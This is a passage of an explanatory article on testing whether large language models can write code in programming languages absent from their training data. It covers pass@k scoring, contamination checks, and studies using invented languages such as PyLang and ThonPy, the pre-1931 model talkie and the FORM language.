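# Testing whether a language model can generalise to a programming language it has never seen

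## The question the test asks, and the terms it needs

A held-out-language test measures whether a large language model can write working programs in a programming language that was not in its training data. A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. The same training enables it to answer questions and write code. Researchers give the model information about the unfamiliar language, set it programming problems, run the programs it writes and compare the results with those in a language it can already use well, such as Python.

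Researchers use unfamiliar languages because ordinary coding tests are ambiguous. A model that writes good Python may have learned to program, meaning it can break a problem into steps, pick a method and express that method under whatever rules a language imposes. Or it may have learned the patterns that recur in the enormous quantity of Python on the internet, so that a request for a sorted list produces the lines that usually follow such requests. Most models probably do some of both. Either can produce correct Python, so a test in Python cannot distinguish them. Further training on Python does not help, as *Syntax Without Semantics* (Bannihatti Kumar, Makhija and colleagues, 2026) points out, because a researcher cannot separate what the model has just learned from what it had already absorbed from billions of lines of Python. In a language the model has never seen, those patterns are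 missing or at least less useful, so the model has to rely on something else to succeed.

### What a programming language is

A programming language is a notation for instructions, together with rules that fix what each instruction does. Here is a three-line program in Python:

```
total = 0
for n in [2, 3, 5]: total = total + n
print(total)
```

The first line stores the number 0 under the name "total". The second goes through the list 2, 3, 5 and adds each number to the total. The third displays the result, which is 10.

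Syntax is the set of rules for which strings of characters are valid programs. Python requires the colon in the second line, so without it the text is not a valid program, even though a human reader would still see what the author meant. Semantics is the set of rules for what a valid program does when it runs. If the second line ended in "total = n", the program would still be valid, but each number would overwrite the one before and the program would print 5. The two sets of rules can vary independently. If a language designer kept the same syntax but made the plus sign mean multiplication, the same three lines would print 0.

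An interpreter is a program that runs code in a given language and returns output or an error message. Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues invented a language called PyLang for a test of this kind, and the interpreter they wrote for it has three stages. A lexer cuts the text into tokens, such as "total", "=" and "0". A parser arranges the tokens in a tree that records which parts belong together. An evaluator then carries out the instructions in the tree. In this design, a missing colon stops the parser, but code that mistakenly overwrites a total still parses, and the mistake shows up only as a wrong answer.

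A specification is the full description of a language. It may be a manual, a grammar (the syntax rules in a formal notation) or the interpreter's source code.

### How a model comes by its skill

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of a model's training. The developer adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts text well across a huge collection that includes a lot of public code. Fine-tuning changes the weights again by training the finished model further on a smaller set of examples. In-context learning doesn't change the weights. The model learns from material in its prompt, the text it receives along with a request, and the effect lasts only while that material stays there.

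Transfer is success in the held-out language that comes from skill acquired in other languages. Contamination occurs when the training data includes the test's language, problems or solutions. It is the main threat to the experiment because it can produce the same high score as transfer without any of that skill.

Strictly, a language is held out only if it appears nowhere in the model's training data when the experiment begins. A scarce language appears there in small amounts and is a weaker substitute. A known language has abundant training data and is used for comparison.

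### The test from start to finish

The researcher first has to invent a language or choose an obscure existing one. Inventing one gives more control. For *CFLBENCH*, Rustagi, Sohn and colleagues built 19 small languages that share a compact vocabulary and differ in control flow, the rules that determine which instruction runs next. Choosing an existing language saves the work of writing an interpreter and a manual. For *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) used five "esoteric" languages, whose designers made them awkward on purpose. One of them, Brainfuck, has eight commands and a strip of memory cells. These languages have a little public code, so they are scarce rather than strictly held out. With either kind, the researcher has to decide how closely the language should resemble the ones the model knows and make sure it can express the solutions. PyLang and the five esoteric languages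 are all Turing-complete, so in principle they can express any computation that Python can.

The test also needs evidence that the model has not seen the language. This is hard to get for real languages, because model developers seldom publish a full account of their training data. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (2026) assumes that the models it tests had no exposure to two young languages, Gleam and MoonBit, and acknowledges that it cannot verify this. Deciding what evidence is good enough is a judgment, and readers may reasonably set a different standard.

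A model with no information about a language can write in it only by luck, so the researcher also has to teach it the language. The researcher can fine-tune the model on solved problems or put the specification in the prompt. *Bridging the Knowledge Void* (2026) compares fine-tuning and retrieved documentation with a system that explores the language by trying things out and checking the results. Rustagi and colleagues give the model a few example programs and the results of running the programs it writes. The choice of method affects what a good score means. Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned their models on solutions to 2,250 problems in PyLang, which is very different preparation from having only a manual in the prompt.

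The researcher then needs problems, usually short tasks (read some input, print an answer), each with tests that pair an input with its correct output. Sharma and Chopra use 80 problems, ranging from adding two integers to classical algorithms such as finding the longest increasing subsequence, with six tests each. Published problems make it easy to compare results with earlier work, but a model may remember the Python solution to one and only have to translate it into the new language. For *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced OpenAI's Codex model, Chen, Tworek and colleagues wrote 164 Python problems by hand because public code already contained solutions to problems from many sources. They knew of more than ten repositories of solutions for the competition site Codeforces alone.

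The researcher must decide how much help the model gets before its answer is scored. In the simplest version, the model submits one program without running it first. Sharma and Chopra also try versions in which the model sees the interpreter's output and error messages and can revise its program over up to five rounds. A coding agent, a model that can edit files and execute programs on its own, has even more freedom. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) tests six such agents. Metaprogramming here means writing a program in a known language that generates the program in the held-out language. Whether a program produced this way should count as a success depends on what the researcher wanted to find out.

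The last step is to compare the model's scores on the same problems in the held-out language and in a known language. The comparison is needed because a model that solves 60% of the problems in the held-out language may have failed the rest because of the language, or because it couldn't solve them in any language. The transfer gap is the score in the known language minus the score in the held-out language, so 90% in Python and 60% in the held-out language give a gap of 30 percentage points. The researcher has to choose the known language and decide whether the model may use all of its features. Python has a built-in sorting function, for example, and if the held-out language has none, part of the gap reflects the extra work of writing one rather than unfamiliarity with the language. A restricted control, which is a known language limited to the features that the held-out language offers,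 is meant to remove that difference.

### Scores

The problem pass rate is the share of problems for which the model's program passes every test. Some researchers add a test pass rate, the share of individual tests passed, which gives credit for partly correct programs. This rate can mislead, because where every correct output is "yes" or "no", a program that always prints "no" may pass half the tests. Sharma and Chopra give no partial credit.

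The parse rate is the share of answers that the parser accepts, whether or not they are correct. *Diagnosing CFG Interpretation in LLMs* (2026) calls this the "syntax validity rate", and Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues report the reverse, the share of problems for which the answer fails to parse. Suppose that a model answers 50 problems, that 45 of its programs parse and that 30 pass every test. Its parse rate is 90% and its problem pass rate is 60%, because 15 of the programs are valid but wrong. *DSL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of special-purpose languages, reports this difference as the "syntax-semantic gap". A low parse rate means that the model has not mastered the grammar, while a high parse rate with a low pass rate suggests that it has trouble with the semantics or with the problem itself. A program can parse and pass every test and still be poor code, and *CangjieBench* (2026) notes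 that its own scores do not measure whether a program is idiomatic or maintainable.

Models also answer with some randomness, so one prompt can yield a working program on the first attempt and a broken one on the second. Pass@k allows for this. It is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts passes every test. The obvious way to measure it is to make k attempts at each problem and count, but Chen and colleagues warn that the result can vary a good deal from run to run. They make a larger number of attempts, n, count the c correct ones, and calculate for each problem

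pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

before averaging over all problems. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. The fraction is therefore the share of all possible selections of k attempts that contain nothing but failures, and subtracting it from 1 leaves the share with at least one success.

Take five attempts, of which two are correct and three are not.

- For k = 1 the fraction is 3/5, so pass@1 is 0.4, simply the proportion of correct attempts.
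- For k = 2 there are ten ways to choose two attempts out of five, and three of those pairs consist of two failures. Pass@2 is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7.
- For k = 4 the fraction is zero, because nobody can choose four failures from three, and pass@4 is 1.

If the test had a second problem and all five attempts at it were wrong, that problem would score 0 at every k. The averages over the two problems would be 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.35 for pass@2.

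Chen and colleagues show that computing 1 − (1 − 0.4)^k from the success rate of 0.4 gives a biased estimate, which is too low on average. For k = 2 it gives 0.64 instead of 0.7, because it allows the same failed attempt to appear twice in a pair. Chen and colleagues' own formula is still used, for instance in *CodeForge-MA* (2026).

A model's score can depend heavily on k. Codex solved 28.8% of the 164 problems with a single attempt at each, and 70.2% with 100 attempts. The second figure is a best case, because it assumes someone already has the tests and can use them to pick a correct program from the hundred. Chen and colleagues also found that more random sampling works better when k is large, since only one attempt has to succeed. A transfer gap is hard to interpret unless both scores use the same k.

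### Where the idea comes from

Machine-learning researchers routinely test a model on items they kept out of its training. Usually they choose those items at random from one collection, so the test items closely resemble the training items. In a held-out-language test, they keep out a whole category instead, an approach older than the current generation of models.

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, built SCAN, a set of 20,910 short commands, each paired with the sequence of actions that carries it out. "Jump twice", for example, is paired with two jumps. They trained recurrent neural networks, an older type of language model, on a random 80% of the commands, and the best network got 99.8% of the remainder right. They then trained networks on a different split, in which "jump" appeared only on its own, while "walk", "run" and "look" still appeared in every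 combination. On the combinations with "jump", the best network scored 1.2%. When Lake and Baroni held back "turn left" in the same way, however, the best score was 90.3%. They attribute this to the other training examples, where the turning action occurred throughout, in commands such as "walk left". These networks are now of only historical interest, and *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) soon reported a substantially better architecture. The "turn left" result is still a useful caution that a model may be able to learn something held out of training from the examples that remain.

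Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, tested image recognition models by holding out one domain at a time and training on the others. For example, with handwritten digits rotated to six angles, a model trains on five angles and is tested on the sixth. (Their term "leave-one-domain-out cross-validation" refers to a way of choosing between candidate models using only the training domains, not to this test.) They also ask researchers to limit and disclose any use of the test domain in choosing a model's settings. Rewriting a prompt repeatedly until the score in the held-out language goes up is a similar use of test data, so it should also be limited and disclosed.

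In *GenCodeSearchNet*, Diera, Dahou and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to programming languages through code search, the task of matching an English description to the right piece of code. They observed that nobody knew how such models would perform on languages outside the training data, and they proposed fine-tuning smaller models on Python alone before testing them on Go, Java, JavaScript, Ruby, PHP and R. This keeps those six languages out of fine-tuning, but a large general-purpose model will almost certainly have seen them all in pretraining.

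## Making sure the model has not seen the language

To test a model on an unseen language, a researcher can invent one, keep a real one out of the model's training data, or settle for one so rare that the model has probably seen little of it. All three approaches are open to contamination, so each needs some evidence that the language was absent from training. For most commercial models, that evidence is indirect.

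### Inventing a language

A model cannot have been trained on programs in a language that did not exist when its developer collected the training data. PyLang met this condition when Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues first tested models on it. Even with a new language, the test problems may be old ones with many Python solutions online, and the designer may have borrowed most of the rules from languages that are well represented in the training data.

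An invented language may no longer be unseen once it is published. Other researchers need the manual, the interpreter, the problems and preferably the reference solutions to check a result, so the inventor normally publishes them. The developer of the next model may then collect them with the rest of the web as training data. Only models whose training data predates publication are therefore certain not to have seen the language. If a newer model does better on the same test, the improvement may come from better programming ability or from training on the published material.

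Researchers can delay the problem by keeping part of the test private, or by replacing the test from time to time, as Sharma and Chopra plan to do with theirs. However, outsiders cannot check a private interpreter for bugs. Privacy is also incomplete, because anyone who tests a model on a company's servers sends that company the manual and the problems. The terms of service determine whether the company may train on them.

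A more informative approach is to write a second language of about the same difficulty and test the newer model on both. If the model does much better in the published language, the likely reason is that it has already seen that language.

### Withholding a real language from training

Researchers who train their own model can choose its training data. For *Multi-lingual Evaluation of Code Generation Models* (2023), Athiwaratkun, Gouda and colleagues at Amazon Web Services collected 101 gigabytes of Python, 177 of Java and 216 of JavaScript from public code on GitHub. They sorted the files by extension (".py" for Python) and discarded any that the language's parser rejected. They trained some models on 210 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of a single language, and others on 210 billion tokens of each language. The models had between 125 million and 13 billion parameters (weights).

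The team tested the models on MBXP, a set of basic Python problems that it converted into more than ten other languages. A language is "out-of-domain" for a model if the team did not specifically train the model on it. Java is out-of-domain for the Python-only models, and PHP is out-of-domain for every model.

The models solved some problems in out-of-domain languages. Python-only models did well in Java, while Java-only models solved almost nothing in Python. The similarity between the two languages cannot explain this difference on its own, because it is the same in both directions.

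Athiwaratkun and colleagues propose that other languages had leaked into the training files, an effect they call data "spillover". One of their examples is a Python script that writes out a JavaScript file. The script has a Python extension, and it parses as Python because the JavaScript is inside quotation marks, so it passes both filters. Websites built with Python often contain JavaScript in this way, and programmers also mention other languages in comments. Code for Numba, a tool for running Python on graphics processors, is harder still to classify because it looks like Python but follows different semantics. Training on whole projects would also have let in other languages, because one project often contains files in several, but the team avoided this by filtering file by file.

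Two comparisons fit the explanation. In Python, the three-language models scored about the same as the Python-only models, as expected if Java and JavaScript files contain very little Python. In JavaScript, every single-language model got a reasonable score, and the larger three-language models clearly beat the JavaScript-only ones, as expected if Python and Java files often contain JavaScript. The three-language models' training data also had three times as much code in total, but this is a less likely explanation for their JavaScript gain because it should have raised their Python scores too.

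Spillover is still a hypothesis. A direct test would be to remove the embedded code, retrain the model and see whether the out-of-domain scores fall. Athiwaratkun and colleagues say that the boundary between true generalisation and spillover is somewhat unclear in their results.

Their prompts also revealed some of the target language's syntax, because each problem came with the opening line of a function in that language. But a Ruby function can begin almost exactly like a Python one, so the models sometimes continued in Python. Adding three solved examples to the prompt helped most in the out-of-domain languages, where far fewer programs then failed to compile or parse.

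Xu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *CRUXEVAL-X*, reported a similar result for phi-1 and phi-1.5, two small Microsoft models. They did not train these models themselves, but describe them as trained only on English and Python. Given a short function, the models had to predict its output for a given input or find an input that would produce a given output. There were 500 problems, each translated into 19 languages.

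When predicting outputs, phi-1.5 was right on 25.6% of the problems in Python and on 16% to 26% in the other languages. Some of this probably reflects generalisation across languages, as Xu and colleagues argue, but the scores are weak evidence about an unseen language. The researchers found that about 40% of the 128 problems phi-1.5 got right in Python could be answered straight from the input. In one, the function received "zej" and "owc" and returned "zej", which a model can guess without understanding the code.

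The results for finding inputs are stranger, because both models scored higher in a language they were never taught than in Python, which they were trained on. Phi-1 scored 11.8% in Python and 23.6% in Perl, and phi-1.5 scored 25.8% in Python and 34.4% in Shell, the language of command-line scripts. It is more likely that some languages make the answers easier to guess or format than that the models are better at Perl or Shell than at Python.

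The individual answers are more informative than the averages. Of the 128 problems that phi-1.5 solved in Python, it also solved 79 in PHP but only 51 in Racket, whose notation is much less like Python's. In one problem, a function sorts a list and returns the first three items. For the list 5, 8, 1, 3, 0, phi-1.5 gave the correct answer of 0, 1, 3 in Python and PHP. In Racket it answered 5, 8, 1, which are the first three items of the unsorted list. The model seems to be applying its knowledge of Python, which works when the new language is similar enough. But spillover could also produce this pattern, because a collection of Python files may well contain more PHP than Racket. We cannot tell from Xu and colleagues' results which explanation is right.

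### Withholding everything after a date

Filtering by date avoids having to recognise a language inside other files, because documents older than the language cannot contain it. In *Introducing talkie* (April 2026), Levine, Duvenaud and Radford describe an extreme case. Their model, talkie, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, taken from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law. They chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because works of that age are in the public domain in the United States. The first digital computers came later, so the collection should contain no programming language.

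For comparison, they trained a "modern twin" with the same architecture and amount of computation on FineWeb, a collection of text from today's web.

They then tested whether such models could learn Python from examples. They ran matched pairs of vintage and modern models on HumanEval, the 164 problems that Chen and colleagues wrote to test Codex. The prompt contained a few randomly chosen Python functions, and the score was pass@100.

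The vintage models did far worse than the modern ones, though they improved slowly and steadily with scale. Their correct answers were all either simple one-line programs, such as one that adds two inputs, or small changes to one of the examples. For the best of these answers, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model had to write the decoder. It copied the encoding line and changed only a plus sign to a minus.

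Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It may, but pass@100 makes it hard to tell. A model that mostly copies the example, with small random changes, has a fair chance of producing the minus sign at least once in 100 attempts. Knowing how many attempts succeeded and what the failed ones changed would help to settle this.

The gap between the twins also reflects the quality of their training text, not only whether they had seen code. All of talkie's training text had to be transcribed from physical documents, and older software for reading scanned pages makes many mistakes. In controlled experiments, Levine and colleagues found that models trained on such transcriptions achieved only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions with the same amount of computation. Simple automatic cleaning raised that to about 70%. Talkie still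 performed similarly to its twin on core language understanding and numeracy, so it was not a poor model in general.

A more basic limit is that talkie has learned no other programming languages from which skill could transfer. The experiment tests whether a model can pick up programming from ordinary prose and a handful of examples. To study transfer by this method, a researcher would need a later training cutoff that includes decades of older languages but excludes the language under test.

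Even a cutoff of 1930 was hard to enforce. Levine and colleagues describe vintage models as free of contamination by construction, but they also report that their filter missed some later text. The filter searched each document for short runs of words that did not belong to the period. An earlier version of talkie with 7 billion parameters knew about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and his New Deal laws, and the 13-billion version knows some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Modern text can get in through a misdated document, or through a modern introduction or footnotes in an old book. The newer AI systems that the team tried for transcribing the scans also sometimes inserted modern facts.

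None of this shows that Python got into the training data. The reported leaks concern the 1930s and 1940s, long before Python existed, and the poor coding results suggest that the models had seen little or no code. But a misdated document can come from any year, so the date on a collection doesn't prove that it contains no Python.

Levine and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a current model, to grade the answers of talkie's conversational version during training, and later trained it on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. After this kind of training, the 7-billion-parameter version wrote in the numbered lists typical of modern web articles. The base model is the better subject for a held-out-language test because it has not had this additional modern influence.

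### Choosing a scarce language

Few researchers can afford to train a large model, and many want to test the leading commercial models. The easiest way to test an existing model is to use a rare language, but the model has probably seen some of it, so the researcher has to estimate how much.

Researchers usually estimate how much of a language a model has seen by counting public repositories, the project folders that programmers publish on sites such as GitHub. Sharma and Chopra cite such counts for their esoteric languages. ITPro, a technology news site, reported on a project in which researchers had GPT-5 learn Idris, a language with about 2,000 public repositories. Bhaskar Krishnamachari, a professor who described the project in a blog post, said that AI tools can now "transcend their initial training". But 2,000 repositories could hold many thousands of programs, so success in Idris shows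 that a model can do well in a language with little training data but does not show how it would do with none.

Repository counts are also a rough measure of exposure. They don't account for repository size or duplication. They exclude any code that the model's developer bought or generated. They also exclude manuals, textbooks and forum discussions, from which a model may learn more about a language than it would from many uncommented programs.

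Searching the training data is better where the data is open. Xu and colleagues compared their test problems with Stack v2, a 67.5-terabyte collection of code from GitHub, and found an overlap of 0.8%. A researcher can search for a language in the same way. Searching by file extension would miss the embedded code that Athiwaratkun and colleagues describe, and searching by name does not work for a language like Go, whose name is a common word. It is better to search for commands or combinations of symbols that occur in no other language. Finding none is good evidence that models trained on that collection have not seen the language, but much weaker evidence about a commercial model, whose developer may have used other sources as well.

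A third check is to compare the language's release date with the model's training cutoff. A language released after the cutoff should not be in the model's training data. Young languages such as Gleam and MoonBit are attractive for this reason, but newness alone does not guarantee that the model has not seen them. Designers often publish drafts and early versions long before an official release. The stated cutoff may also cover only pretraining, with newer material added during fine-tuning.

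### Asking for programs without documentation

All of these checks look at what the model might have been trained on. A researcher can also ask the model to write programs in the language without giving it any documentation, which it should fail to do if it has never seen the language.

Chargeishvili (2026), in *LLM-Based Form Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning*, used this test on FORM, a language for manipulating very large algebraic expressions. Particle physicists rely on it, but few other people use it. Chargeishvili argues, with the test as evidence, that FORM appears "negligibly or not at all" in models' training data, even though Jos Vermaseren created it in 1984 and it has a reference manual and a published tutorial.

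The models all had openly available weights and ranged from Qwen3-8B, with 8 billion parameters, to GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, with 756 billion. Each made one attempt per task. One set had 100 tasks, each describing a computation in plain English, and a program passed if it ran without an error. No model produced a valid program. A second set had 44 tasks based on the tutorial. Chargeishvili ran four of the models on these without documentation, excluding the two GLM models, and none wrote a valid program.

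A third set, of 32 harder tasks with several steps, gave a very different result. GLM-5.3 completed 46.9% of them without documentation, as judged by another model against a list of requirements. To check that the judge was not passing wrong answers, Chargeishvili used FORM to subtract each model's result from the reference solution on the 22 tasks that have only one correct result. If the difference was zero, the answer was right.

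| Model | Tasks passed according to the judge, no documentation (of 32) | Correct results, no documentation (of 22) | Correct results, with documentation (of 22) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 46.9% | 7 | 13 |
| GLM-5.2 | 40.6% | 8 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 37.5% | 9 | 12 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.5% | 4 | not available |
| Gemma 4 | 6.2% | 1 | not available |

A program has to run before it can give the right result, so all five models can write at least some valid FORM. Chargeishvili attributes the difference to the type of task, since the 32 tasks are self-contained and resemble general symbolic programming, while the other two sets depend on idioms peculiar to FORM. That is plausible, but even a simple FORM program needs the right declarations and a special closing command. The models must have learned these somewhere, unless the wording of the tasks supplied them. The results are consistent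 with the models having seen a little FORM, so the language is better described as scarce than as held out.

The case also shows that this kind of test can easily mislead. By the usual statistical rule, zero successes in 100 attempts puts the true success rate below about 3%, but only for tasks of the same kind. Chargeishvili would have concluded that the models could write no FORM at all if the testing had stopped after the first two sets.

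Failure is also weak evidence that a model has not seen a language because the model may know half of the language's rules and still make a mistake in every complete program. Success is stronger evidence of exposure, but mainly when the language is unusual. If the held-out language looks like Python, a model may write valid programs in it by writing Python.

A researcher using this test should therefore include easy tasks of several kinds and allow more than one attempt at each. They should also read the failed answers, since a model can score zero on every task because the instructions were unclear, not only because it doesn't know the language. It would also help to run the same test on a newly invented language that looks similar. The model would have to guess in the invented language, so only a better score in the real language would suggest that it had seen the real one before.

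Levine and colleagues used a more gradual measure that could serve the same purpose. They gave a vintage model nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events and calculated how badly it predicted each one. The predictions got worse for events after 1930, most clearly for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. A researcher could make the same calculation for real programs in a language and for versions with the commands replaced by invented ones. If the model predicts the real programs noticeably better, it has probably seen the language, even if it cannot write a working program. The commercial models that researchers most want to test may not provide the probabilities needed for this calculation.

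### How quickly a scarce language can stop being scarce

Chargeishvili mainly wanted to teach a small model FORM, and the result shows how little training it takes to overcome a lack of exposure. DeepSeek-V4 Flash generated candidate programs, FORM ran them, and a second model checked whether they did what the instructions asked. The resulting programs, along with tutorial programs and questions about the language, made up 4,633 training examples. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on them took about 35 minutes on a single graphics processor.

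Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B solved none of the 664 tasks that had a fixed expected output. Afterwards, it solved 97.7% of them without documentation. The best of the much larger models, GLM-5.2, solved 75.5% with part of a FORM guide in its prompt. On the 100 plain-English tasks, fine-tuning took Qwen3-8B from no valid programs to 83%, compared with 65% for GLM-5.3 with the guide. On an earlier version of those tasks, training on a quarter of the examples was enough to reach 76.2%.

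Those last figures count programs that run, including ones that give the wrong answer. In one case, the fine-tuned model had to add up the powers of x from x to x⁵. Its program ran without an error but printed only x⁵, because in FORM, without a sorting command between passes, each pass through the loop replaced the previous total. Of the 89 plain-English tasks whose results Chargeishvili could check, the fine-tuned model got 16 right and the best of the large models got 5. Both numbers are probably too low, because many of the instructions were too vague to determine one answer. The fine-tuned model may also have had an advantage, because similar methods produced its training data and the reference solutions. On the two smaller sets, its results did not differ significantly from those of the best large models.

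The choice of examples mattered as well as their number. A version trained on 2,465 examples, all with fully specified instructions, did almost as well on the 664 fixed-output tasks (96.1%), but only 29% of the programs it wrote for the plain-English set ran. Chargeishvili did not compare Qwen3-8B with a model that lacked its general coding skill, so the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from transfer and how much from the new examples.

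Someone choosing a scarce language may be unable to tell whether a model has had this kind of training. Chargeishvili's training examples were mostly generated by a model and are available only on request. If a company trained its own product on similar private examples, the number of public repositories in the language would not change. Chargeishvili has also published the 840 test tasks with their reference solutions, so later models may learn FORM from the test.

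Companies now have a commercial reason to improve their models in scarce languages. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Advancing coding in low‑resource programming languages* announced better performance in COBOL, Fortran and Visual Basic, which still run important systems but have less code and documentation to learn from than Python or JavaScript. It also introduced two evaluations. MultiLangBench requires a model to build the database program SQLite from scratch, and the other tests moving an existing COBOL program to another language. The figure in Daws (2026), *OpenAI reports 87.4% MultiLangBench pass rate for GPT-6 Astra*, is the share of tests the model passed, averaged across 20 languages, so a database that works only in part still gets credit.

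At least one model developer has deliberately worked on COBOL, so researchers can no longer assume that it is unfamiliar to a model. The same could soon be true of Idris or FORM. Any claim that a language is scarce should therefore name the model version and the date. Where possible, researchers should also ask the developer whether it trained the model specifically on that language.

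## How different the new language is from known ones

A language can be missing from a model's training data and still be almost identical to one the model knows well. If someone renamed Python's "print" to "show", the result would strictly be a held-out language, but any competent model could use it after reading one sentence of instructions. Researchers therefore need to work out how much the held-out language differs from known ones, as well as whether the model has seen it. A language can differ from Python in its words, its rules, its features or its whole way of computing, and each kind of difference tests a different ability.

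### One task in four invented languages

Take the task of adding up the even numbers in a list called xs. For the list 3, 4, 8, 5 the answer is 12. In Python:

```
total = 0
for x in xs:
    if x % 2 == 0:
        total = total + x
print(total)
```

The percent sign gives the remainder after a division, so the third line checks whether x is even.

The simplest way to make a new language is to rename the keywords. Here "for" becomes "vorp", "in" becomes "zil", "if" becomes "mub" and "print" becomes "quat":

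```
total = 0
vorp x zil xs:
    mub x % 2 == 0:
        total = total + x
quat(total)
```

The model has to learn four words and use them consistently. It can do that by writing the program in Python and then substituting the words one for one, a step that a text editor's find-and-replace command could do just as well. A high score shows that the model can follow a word list while programming in what is otherwise Python.

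A designer can instead keep every word and change one rule of meaning. Positions in a Python list count from 0, so xs[0] is the first item. Suppose the new language counts from 1 and treats xs[0] as an error. The original Python program still works, because it goes through the items without mentioning their positions, and a model could pass this test without having read the new rule. The rule matters only in a program that uses positions:

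```
total = 0
for i in range(1, len(xs) + 1):
    if xs[i] % 2 == 0:
        total = total + xs[i]
print(total)
```

A Python programmer would normally write the second line as "for i in range(len(xs))", which for a list of four items produces the positions 0 to 3. A model that writes this line gets an error. Every time it uses a position, it must follow the specification instead of a pattern that appears throughout its training data.

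Removing features makes a language smaller without making the rest of it unfamiliar. Suppose there is no "for" loop and no remainder operator, but the language still has "while", which repeats some lines as long as a condition holds. For lists without negative numbers, this program works:

```
total = 0
i = 0
while i < len(xs):
    r = xs[i]
    while r > 1:
        r = r - 2
    if r == 0:
        total = total + xs[i]
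    i = i + 1
print(total)
```

The inner loop keeps subtracting 2 from a copy of the item until only 0 or 1 is left. The model has to build the missing operation from simpler ones, but every line is still valid Python. It can therefore use everything it has learned about Python and only has to avoid certain parts. PyLang is partly a language of this kind, because it lacks some of Python's features.

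The interpreter has to enforce the removal, because a model may ignore an instruction to restrict itself. In *Evaluating In-Context Learning of Libraries for Code Generation*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2023) told models to solve Python problems with particular functions defined in the prompt. GPT-4 used those functions in 83% to 90% of its programs, depending on how the prompt presented them, and GPT-3.5 in only 19% to 27%.

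The most distant variant uses a different model of computation. In a stack language, new values go on top of a pile, and each operation takes its inputs from the top and puts its result back there.

```
0
xs each { dup 2 mod 0 = if { + } else { drop } }
print
```

The program first puts 0, the running total, on the stack. For every item, "each" places the item on top and runs the code in the outer braces. With the item 4, the stack holds 0 and 4. "Dup" copies the 4, and "2 mod" replaces the copy with its remainder, 0. "0 =" checks whether the remainder is zero. It is, so "+" adds the 4 to the total. If the item is odd, the check fails and "drop" removes the item.

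No variable holds the total here, so the model has to keep track of what is on the stack after every word. Even so, it could write the solution in Python and translate it step by step, as compilers do. It may also have learned real stack languages such as Forth and PostScript. "each" does much the same job as Python's "for", so a designer who wanted the language to be less like Python would leave it out.

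### What renaming does to a score

Patel and colleagues measured how renaming functions affected models from 2023. They used VisProg, a collection of 20 ready-made functions for working with images. The models read descriptions of all the functions and wrote short programs that called them, for example to label the objects in a photograph. The researchers then replaced the function names with synonyms or random strings. The scores below are for the labelling task, out of 100. They combine the share of labels that were right with the share of objects the program found.

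| Model | Original names | Synonyms | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 63.8 | 60.3 | 58.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 42.2 | 26.3 | 24.0 |
| Llama-2 | 24.1 | 21.3 | 16.5 |

Replacing VisProg's names with synonyms hurt GPT-3.5's performance almost as much as replacing them with random strings. Synonyms are as informative as the original names, so the model had probably seen VisProg before, which is also how Patel and colleagues interpret the result. Llama-2's performance fell more with random strings than with synonyms. A name like "crop" describes what the operation does, so replacing it with random letters removes that information as well as any benefit from having seen the name before. A test that renames keywords should therefore use both synonyms and random strings to separate these two effects.

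Patel and colleagues also renamed the keywords of Isabelle, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. They report that GPT-4 showed a "non-trivial capability" to learn a new language from its prompt. But renaming keywords leaves Isabelle's grammar and logic unchanged, so a model that had already learned Isabelle would have had to learn only the new keywords.

### Changing a rule the model already knows

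*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) asked models to program in ThonPy, a fictional language identical to Python except that indexing starts at 1 instead of 0. It used the 164 HumanEval problems. For 111 of these, the standard Python solution passes the tests in either language, so only the other 53 show whether a model has adapted.

On all 164 problems, GPT-4's pass@1 fell from 87.4% in Python to 68.2% in ThonPy. On the 53 problems, it fell from 82.5% to 40.5%, a drop more than twice as large. GPT-3.5 fell from 68.9% to 25.1% on the same 53. Both models are now outdated, but the difference between the two sets of problems shows that a researcher who changes a rule and then tests on problems that seldom involve it will underestimate the effect.

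Wu and colleagues also checked whether the models had understood the rule. They asked for the result of simple expressions, such as the character at position 4 of "qrstu", which is "t" when counting from 1 and "u" when counting from 0. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 got 91% of these right, so it usually understood the rule but often failed to apply it in a longer program. GPT-3.5 got only 26% right, so its low score in ThonPy may mean that it never understood the instruction.

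Wu and colleagues point out that a model can't always write the program in Python and then add 1 to every position. This fails for dictionaries, a Python structure that finds items by a label instead of a position. If the label is the number 3, it must stay 3. Unlike word substitution, an altered rule of this kind requires some understanding of what the program is doing.

A language that differs from Python can still resemble other languages the model knows. ThonPy counts from 1, as MATLAB and R do, so it combines two familiar things. Wu and colleagues found a clearer case when they asked models to add two-digit numbers in bases other than the usual 10. Base 9, which has no digit 9, is closer to base 10 than base 16 is, but programmers often use base 16. Reasoning step by step, GPT-4 got 98% of the sums right in base 10, 74% in base 16 and only 39% in base 9. Borrowing an unusual rule from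 a well-known language may therefore make the test easier than it looks.

### Swapped and invented symbols

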